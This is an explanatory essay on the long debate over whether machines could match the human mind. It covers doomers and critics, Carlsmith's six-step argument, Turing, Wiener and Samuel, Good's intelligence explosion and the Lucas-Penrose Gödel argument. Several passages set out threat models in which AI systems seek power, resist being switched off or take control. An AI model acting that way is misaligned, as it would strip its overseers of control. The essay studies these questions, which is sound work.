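# Doomers, Critics and the Question of Whether Machines Could Match the Human Mind

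## What were the two sides arguing about?

Since the 1940s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine could match the human mind. Almost as early, people began warning that machines equal to humans might go on to surpass them, and that humans might then lose control, which made the question practically important. People who give this warning must believe that such machines are possible, and for decades many who dismissed it denied that they were.

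Both sides use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a machine able to do the full range of human mental work, though definitions vary a good deal. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI for them as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a standard almost no human meets. Both sides also talk about superintelligence, a machine much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, and about language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one.

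Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a different machine running the right computation would think too. This gives people who accept it a reason to expect that machines can match minds. Rejecting it does not rule that out, since a machine might get the same results another way, much as aircraft fly without flapping.

### Doomers, critics and people who are neither

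A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI could well destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. The word was in use by 2008 on internet forums about "peak oil", whose members expected society to collapse once oil production began to fall. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a young man who had stopped trying, and the following year the word spread through arguments about climate change. By late 2023 it had reached headlines about AI, such as TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. It is often an insult, but people still use it, partly because nobody has found another label as short. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, use it to insult their opponents, and Field lists it as an example of the name-calling that has made the debate tribal.

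Doomers differ on how likely they think extinction is. Some think it plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it. Others, including the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, think it highly probable. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the camp. People in these circles like to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. Field gives two extremes, 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher.

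A critic is someone who rejects the doomers' case, whether because they think machines cannot match minds or for some other reason. (The column in TheWrap instead uses "critics" for the doomers themselves, as critics of AI.) A critic can still think very highly of the machines. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk interviews a veteran of the AI industry who has argued that something like AGI may already exist, but who considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

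Many people fit neither label well. An AI safety advocate works to prevent harm from very capable AI, but may think disaster unlikely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, rejects forecasts that AGI is close and blames doomers for feeding the hype, yet he also attacks AI companies for professing concern for safety without acting on it. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a faction of "reformers" who worry about biased policing, surveillance and badly paid data work, and who regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Some of them see doomers and the industry's boosters as similar because both, as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* puts it, proclaim the technology's awesome power.

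Field's survey also shows that the line between the two sides was unclear. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The sample was small, and only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

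### The argument for AI risk in six steps

Doomers have made their case in many forms. One of the clearest comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In slightly simplified form, it runs as follows. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and will model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve.
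2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
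6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The idea that power helps with almost any objective links the middle steps. A system with a badly chosen objective would therefore have a reason to gain power and to resist anyone who tried to take it away, even if it didn't hate people. The doomers' usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only objective.

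The older dispute bears on step 1, which the philosopher David Thorstad labels "Possibility" in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. This step closely resembles the possibility claim, the claim that a machine could equal human performance at every kind of mental work, but Carlsmith's version adds a date, a price and the ability to plan. It also requires superiority only at the tasks that bring power, so a machine that planned better than every general but couldn't write a decent poem would satisfy it.

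Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, and so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1–2) × … × P(6, given 1–5)

Multiplying several probabilities together quickly gives a small number. Someone who gave each of the six steps a 60% chance would put the whole chain at just under 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022.

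The same formula explains why denying the possibility claim was once the quickest way to dismiss everything else. If the first factor is zero, so is the product. Nobody has to ask whether companies would want machines that can never exist, whether engineers could control their objectives or whether anyone could switch them off. Schneier on Security recalls that leading AI researchers who now warn of disaster, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spent many years arguing with critics who doubted that a computer could ever mimic the abilities of the human mind.

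Critics who attack a later step have a harder task because they must predict how engineers, companies and unbuilt machines will behave. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which challenges steps 3 and 4, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which challenges step 5. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out in formal premises the related objection that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, such as gaining access to weapons or control of an automated economy, and that people could intervene at each one. These objections may be good, but they usually show that catastrophe is less likely without ruling it out, and a doomer can answer that even a small chance of extinction justifies a good deal of effort. A proof that no machine can match the mind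 would rule out such a catastrophe without any forecasting.

If such a proof showed only that machines must always fail at some particular kind of thinking, it would not refute step 1 unless that kind of thinking mattered for research, strategy or persuasion.

Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who survey and reject critics' arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, dispute that breaking one link in the argument for AI risk is enough to defeat it. They quote a critic who says AI must meet many conditions before it threatens humanity, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse". They answer that AI already does harm, and that a harmless machine would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Both points are fair, but they concern misuse by people. The critic's logic still holds against Carlsmith's argument, which is about machines that nobody controls.

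### Four ways to say that machines cannot do it

"Machines will never match people" can express at least four beliefs, and the same speaker often slides from one to another.

The boldest objection is that no machine of any kind could match the human mind. But the brain looks very much like a physical system that does everything a mind does. If it works by physical law, some other arrangement of matter should be able to do the same. The physicist Stephen Hawking argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than human brains do. A critic who rejects this argument has to hold that something in human thought lies outside physical mechanism. That position is consistent, and it may be a natural one for someone who believes in an immaterial soul.

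A more modest belief is that no digital computer could match the human mind. Critics who hold this view accept that the brain is physical but think it does something no program can reproduce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, the view's best-known defender, suspects that this depends on physics nobody yet understands. If he is right, a different kind of machine that used the same physics might still match the mind.

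Both of these are in-principle objections: if they are sound, better engineering makes no difference. The remaining two are practical objections.

One argument is that a particular method cannot produce a machine that matches the human mind. From the 1950s to about 1990, critics usually targeted programs that manipulated word-like symbols according to rules; lately they have targeted language models. A critic can be right about a method even if machines could match the human mind, because researchers can switch to another method. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. AI safety researchers were more inclined to agree than academics, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 2.40, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

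The other claim is that machines will not match the human mind soon. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat this as a separate mistake from claiming that it is impossible. They cite versions that put superintelligence hundreds or even thousands of years away, along with a well-known comparison to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They reply that nobody knows how long it will take to make such machines safe, so a long wait is no reason to put off starting. They compare delay to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. People who say this accept that such machines may eventually be built. They can reject Carlsmith's date of 2070, but Carlsmith notes that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period.

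The distinctions matter because different evidence bears on each belief. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). No computer managed it in that time, which was good evidence against Simon's judgment of timing but very weak evidence that a machine could never do it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov.

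### Playing chess and having a mind

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now beats every human player. Nobody disputes this, but people still disagree about whether the program thinks. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a critic who attributes computers' success at chess to "brute force rather than general cognition", meaning that they examine enormous numbers of positions very fast.

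The possibility claim is about what a machine can do. Whether the machine has a mind involves two further questions: whether it understands what its words or moves mean, and whether it is conscious, meaning that it has any experiences. Someone can expect machines to do every job a person can do and still answer no to both.

Doomers generally say that their argument depends only on how well machines perform. Yampolskiy's earlier catalog of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), includes the claim that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, and dismisses it on the ground that the risk does not depend on machines having experiences. Carlsmith's six steps are consistent with this, since they describe systems by what they do and never mention consciousness. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win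 and leave the answer "between you and your dictionary".

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the question of whether a machine really wants anything cannot be set aside so easily, because the answer bears on what the machine will do next. This is hard to see in chess, where the human loses either way. The objection has more force outside chess, because the systems in Carlsmith's argument might try to stop people from switching them off, which Stockfish never does. So the two sides can agree on everything Stockfish does and still disagree about whether a machine could pursue aims across the wider world without wanting things as people do.

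### The dispute in dates

- **1940s and 1950s:** Researchers compare brains with computing machines, and Alan Turing's 1950 paper answers the early objections.
- **1961:** The philosopher John Lucas uses a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that minds are not machines. Penrose takes up the argument in 1989.
- **1960s and 1970s:** The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that formal rules cannot capture human skill.
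- **1980:** The philosopher John Searle argues that running a program is not enough for understanding.
- **2000s to 2014:** Early AI safety advocates argue that human-level machines are possible and dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* in 2014.
- **2022 and 2023:** ChatGPT brings language models to the public, and hundreds of experts and public figures sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
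- **2026:** The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argue in public over whether the doomers are right.

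## How did the first warnings about thinking machines meet the first denials?

British newspapers took up the phrase "electronic brain" in November 1946, after the naval commander Louis Mountbatten gave a speech about a coming "revolution of the mind" and machines that would play chess. Some of the coverage mentioned Frankenstein. Douglas Hartree, a mathematician who worked on early computers, wrote to The Times to object to the phrase, insisting that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and director of the National Physical Laboratory, which was building a national computer, wrote in support of Hartree. He thought the new machines would imitate only the automatic part of the brain.

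Alan Turing, who was designing that computer, expected much more of it. In a talk to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he predicted that the machine would in time take over the jobs of both its "servants", who fed it punched cards, and its "masters", who planned the calculations.

### Jefferson's lecture

The strongest early denial came from Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, where Turing now worked. On June 9, 1949, he lectured to the Royal College of Surgeons on "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Crosthwaite quotes the lecture's most famous passage in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto from what it thought and felt, rather than by "the chance fall of symbols", and know that it had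 done so.

García (2024), in *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*, reconstructs several other arguments from the lecture. Nerves carry electrical signals, as computers do, but hormones and emotion also shape thought, and Jefferson accused physicists of leaving out whatever complicated their picture. A person can lose a large part of the brain without serious loss of memory, while a calculating machine could not survive comparable damage. Finally, a machine would need not only to use words but also to form new concepts and find words for them by itself.

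As García reads the lecture, Jefferson looked for the cause of the mind in living tissue and denied only that a mechanical arrangement of parts could produce a mind. None of his arguments depended on an immortal soul. His argument from brain damage was weak even then, because it compared brains with the computers of 1949, and he admitted that one could imagine a machine large enough to lose parts and keep working. His demand for new concepts was better, because in it he named something that a machine would have to do.

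The Times asked Turing for a reply. He saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with people in any intellectual field, including writing sonnets, though he thought another machine would appreciate its sonnets better. The British Medical Journal, which printed the lecture, commented that "probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

### The imitation game

He did mean it, and the following year he published a full defense. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a question about a game, which people now call the Turing test:

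1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two, so that voices and looks give nothing away.
2. The interrogator may ask anything, and must decide which of the two is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator.
3. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now go wrong as often as before.

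Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part. Most people know a simpler version of the game, in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Turing allowed only digital computers to play. He thought this excluded very little, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states according to a fixed table. Engineers can therefore write a new program for each new task instead of building a new kind of machine.

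Turing also made a forecast. In about fifty years, he wrote, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Since blind guessing would give 50%, he was predicting machines that fooled people at least three times in ten, which is well short of machines that nobody could detect. The storage was about 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer. Programming worried him more. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so filling the storage would take some sixty people fifty years:

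60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

As a shortcut, Turing suggested writing a much simpler program modeled on a child's mind and then teaching it. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he was more cautious about the date and, as García notes, spoke of a hundred years. No program passed the test by his original deadline, though language models passed versions of it in the 2020s.

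Failing Turing's imitation game proves little, because Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed. In *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, Mark Halpern argues that Turing simply asserts that a machine which fools people must be thinking. Halpern adds that we don't judge other people by their answers, since we accept any human being as a thinker on sight. That is true, but it leaves us with no way to judge a machine, because its appearance is no evidence of whether it thinks. The game also cannot settle whether machines could match the human mind, since five minutes of conversation cannot show whether a machine could run a laboratory or design a bridge.

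### Turing's replies to nine objections

Turing gave much of the paper to objections. Six of them, with his replies, were:

- **Theological:** Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain, or to a machine.
- **"Heads in the sand":** Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope that they are impossible. Turing thought this called for consolation rather than refutation. He suspected that intellectuals felt it most, because they value thinking more highly than others do.
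- **Mathematical:** Gödel's theorem and related results show that any given machine must fail at some questions. Turing answered that nobody had proved people free of such limits.
- **Continuity:** Nerve impulses vary smoothly, while digital computers move in steps. Turing replied that an interrogator could not exploit the difference, because a digital computer can give the right sort of approximate answer.
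- **Informality:** No set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines. Turing distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws of nature that govern their bodies, and said that the absence of one does not imply the absence of the other.
- **Extrasensory perception:** People may have telepathy and machines may not. Turing found the evidence for telepathy overwhelming, and proposed a "telepathy-proof room".

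The remaining three have lasted longer.

**The argument from consciousness.** Turing quoted Jefferson's passage about the sonnet as the best statement of this objection. He replied that if nobody can be sure a machine thinks without being that machine, then nobody can be sure another person thinks without being that person, and each of us is left wondering whether anyone else has a mind. People avoid this problem by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing's alternative was to judge by conversation, as oral examiners do to find out whether a student understands a poem or has only memorized it. He imagined a machine explaining to an examiner that "a spring day" would not scan in its sonnet and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance".

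The dilemma leaves out a third position, that we have a reason to credit other people with minds that does not apply to computers. Each of us knows from our own experience that we are conscious, and other people have the same sort of brain and body. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), accepted the evidence of introspection that people have private mental events, and observed that we usually think of a machine as having no private life. The historian Jessica Riskin complains in The New York Review of Books that Turing's machine was designed to look intelligent from outside, with nothing inside that reflects or interprets. As a fallback, Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery to find out whether a machine could play the game. Someone who cares only about what machines can do may accept that reply without settling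 the rest of the argument.

Critics who make the **argument from disabilities** accept everything that machines have done so far but say that no machine will ever do X. Turing collected examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. People seldom defended such claims. Turing thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Much of the machines' narrowness came from a lack of storage, since room for even a thousand digits was rare until shortly before 1950.

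He also answered some of the examples individually. He replied to the charge that machines cannot make mistakes by saying that a correctly built machine may still draw a false conclusion, for instance when it generalizes from too few cases. A machine playing the game might also get sums wrong on purpose to seem human. In his sample dialogue, the machine takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. He said that trying to build a machine to enjoy strawberries would be idiotic, which does not answer the objection. He suspected that many of these claims were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness, because when someone describes a mechanical method for doing one of these things, the critic tends to find the method too "base" to count.

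This explains well why people were too confident about what machines would never do, but it does not show that a machine can do any particular thing. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

**Lovelace's objection.** In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree quoted this in 1949, but added that it did not rule out a future machine that learned. Turing agreed, and argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any machine with distinct states can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

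Some people put the objection differently and say a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, nobody could learn anything from a machine that worked out the consequences. Turing was right that people can learn this way, but a machine's ability to surprise us doesn't show that it is original, since dice also surprise people and nobody considers them original.

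Turing's better answer to Lovelace was the child machine. A teacher would reward or punish it, making it more likely to repeat some actions and less likely to repeat others, often with little idea of what was going on inside it. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but he said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. If such a machine learned to do something useful that its teacher could not have specified, Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" would no longer describe it, but nobody had yet built a convincing example.

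### How serious was Turing about machines taking control?

In two broadcasts in 1951, Turing discussed what might happen if the critics were wrong. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" he said that people might keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, but nobody worries about it because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

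In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing said more bluntly that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

Historians disagree about how to interpret Turing's warnings. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called them "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot sees "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a "serious edge". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges saw in him something of Frankenstein and "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Others read the broadcasts as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own position, and point out that Turing made much the same argument every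 year from 1947 to 1951.

Turing repeated these remarks, so they are hard to dismiss as a passing joke. A friend also recalled that in Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". But Turing said little about why machines that surpassed people would then control them, and he did not treat the possibility as a reason to stop developing them. He seems to have believed the prediction without being much alarmed by it.

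### Wiener against Samuel

By 1960 computers had moved out of the laboratory. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Fear of computers became a subject for magazines and comic verse. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for Fortune, traces the dread of man-made devices from the sorcerer's apprentice to the androids of science fiction. In a 1961 poem by Felicia Lamport, scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

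Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science in May 1960, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that people who believed this also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

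His counterexample was a program that played checkers. In its simplest form such a program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board) + …

It then plays the move with the highest score. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each feature counts. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses those in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame.

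Wiener thought machines could be dangerous without becoming cleverer than people, and he expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level for a long time. He worried about machines' speed. People might be able to understand everything a machine did but understand it too late, as a driver may see the wall only when the car has already hit it. Machines would also pursue exactly the objective people gave them. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he thought to stop it. A machine trained on war games might win on points but lose the country. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on "intellectual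 laziness" about what people could safely leave to machines.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. Barring rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

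It was odd for Samuel to say this, because he had written the checkers program. He had supplied the rules, the list of features, the aim of winning and the method for adjusting the weights, and the program could not have switched to chess or to trying to lose. But he had not supplied the final weights, and he could hardly have known the moves that beat him, or he would have defended against them. So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of the program's instructions but not of its skill. Samuel's two alternatives do not settle the matter either, since many people who think machines can match the mind accept that human thought is mechanical and see no reason to call the will an illusion.

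Samuel's argument about will was stronger. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, but slaves have wishes of their own, and nothing in Samuel's checkers program resembled a wish. The rest of Wiener's argument, however, doesn't require machines to have wishes. His bottle factory ruins its owner by following the purpose the owner gave it. Samuel's assurance that machines only carry out their programmers' intentions is therefore no comfort if the programmers have stated those intentions badly, and his own program had shown that they might not foresee the results.

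Samuel was an early example of a critic who expected machines to become very capable but still rejected the alarm about them. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. A fuller draft under the same title adds that computers had taken over, or soon would take over, many tasks once thought to be reserved for people, and that this would only have increased Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers.

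### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described what might follow if machines succeeded completely. The philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes the passage in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016). Broken into steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
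2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

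Steps 1 to 3 are nearly a matter of definition, although a machine that surpasses any one designer might still not surpass the thousands of people who together design a modern computer. Step 4 is less certain than Good's "unquestionably" suggests, because it depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose that the first redesign makes a machine 10 points better on some scale, and that each later redesign adds a fraction r of the gain before it. The total gain is then

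10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is one half, the machines never gain more than 20 points in total, however many times they redesign themselves, but if r is 1 or more, the gains have no limit. Good gave no reason in the passage to expect one outcome rather than the other.

The proviso in step 5 contains the whole problem of control, and Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction. His argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it assumes the possibility claim. Floridi rejects the argument at that assumption, calling true AI "utterly implausible", and compares people who worry about such machines to someone imagining monsters in a dark room.

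## Does Gödel's theorem show that a mind is not a machine?

Floridi dismisses true AI without proving it impossible. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas claimed to have such a proof, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Turing had already briefly answered an objection based on the same theorem, but Lucas and later Roger Penrose thought his answer missed the point.

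### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically, so a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can handle addition and multiplication leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. Many mathematicians had hoped for a single system that could prove all such truths.

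Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. This turned "this proof establishes that formula" into a statement about numbers, which the system can express. He then constructed a formula, usually called G, that amounts in code to "G is not provable in this system". The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose the system proves G. It can also check that proof, so it proves that G is provable.
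2. "G is provable" is the denial of G. The system has now proved both G and its denial, so it is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if the system is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. That is exactly what G means, so G is true.

The "if" in the third step matters a great deal. Writing Con for "this system is consistent", Gödel's reasoning establishes

Con → G

and the system can prove that conditional itself. It cannot prove Con alone, because G would follow at once. This is Gödel's second theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

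### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the theorem to machines. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce that system's G as true.
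3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas pointed out that adding G to the machine's axioms produces a machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would have to follow some finite rule for doing so, and that rule would give rise to yet another Gödel sentence. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must specify one definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

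Turing had said in 1950 that beating a machine in this way is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since nobody could beat all machines at once. He also said that people often give wrong answers too. Lucas replied that if his mind is a machine, it is one particular machine, and he only has to beat that one.

Lucas was right about what he had to show, but that makes his task harder, because he must outwit a machine that reasons exactly as he does. If he outwits a machine simple enough for him to understand completely, he has shown only that he is not that machine, and a more powerful machine could outwit it too.

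Lucas also claimed less than people often suppose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if he is right then nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But Lucas thought machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he admitted that the question they fail on is a "niggling" one. He even allowed that a complicated enough electronic system might come to have a mind of its own, though he would then not have called it a machine. That choice of name should matter little to someone who fears what such a system might do.

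### Can people know that they are consistent?

The problem is in step 3. A person can use Gödel's reasoning to prove Con → G, but so can the machine. Lucas can conclude G itself only by adding the premise that the machine is consistent. If the machine is a perfect copy of Lucas, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent.

Lucas knew of this objection and discussed two versions of it. The logician Hartley Rogers argued that Gödel's theorem is no use against mechanism unless people have some special way of asserting their own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that people are machines, but inconsistent ones, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas replied to Putnam that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including 0 = 1, whereas people reject most statements and usually take something back when they notice that they have contradicted themselves.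 He called people's inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies".

That is a fair description of how people behave, but it doesn't show that the principles they reason from are consistent. Lucas himself supplied a good counterexample, the natural assumptions about sets, which seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from them.

He then argued that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency without a formal proof. He thought that a machine could not do this, but that the restriction does not apply to "a mind which is not a machine". This is circular, because it assumes what he was trying to show. It also misapplies Gödel's second theorem, which limits only what a system can prove from its axioms. A computer can print statements that it has not proved. A program could review the long record of arithmetic without a contradiction and report that arithmetic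 is very probably consistent, which is about as much as a careful person can say.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital minds, the claim is that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems. They probably can, but the argument needs them to intuit the consistency of the one system that describes them.

People can also fall into a similar trap. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose cannot believe it without being wrong, while everyone else can accept it, yet nobody concludes that everyone else has a mental power that Penrose lacks. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, because they resemble the paradox "This sentence is false", while a real Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers. That difference is real, but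 Moravec's sentence still shows that a reasoner may be unable to endorse something about itself that others can see, even if it is just as capable as they are.

Daryl McCullough drew a similar conclusion in a review of Penrose, which Sarma (2006) quotes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*. McCullough agreed that we cannot write down our own reasoning as a formal system and be certain that the system is consistent. He took this to be a limit on how well people can reason about their own reasoning, not evidence that computers can do less than people.

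*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes that formal systems have the blind spot at all. It argues that the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify their own consistency in a different sense. Roughly, they can verify a procedure that takes any given derivation and proves that it does not end in a contradiction. They still cannot prove the single sentence Con, so a follower of Lucas can answer that they cannot prove G either. The simpler objection, that Lucas has no right to drop the "if", is stronger.

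### Penrose's version

Penrose first heard a detailed account of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, and it turned him against the view that thinking is computation. He argued against that view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose (1996) answered nine critics of the second book at length.

Penrose's basic conclusion is more careful than Lucas's. He holds that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. He lists three ways the mind could still be a computer. We might follow an algorithm that nobody could know, our reasoning might be unsound, or we might be able to know the algorithm but not that it is the one we use. He argues that none of these is plausible, but he accepts that all three are logically possible,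 so his basic argument is not a proof that the mind is not a computer.

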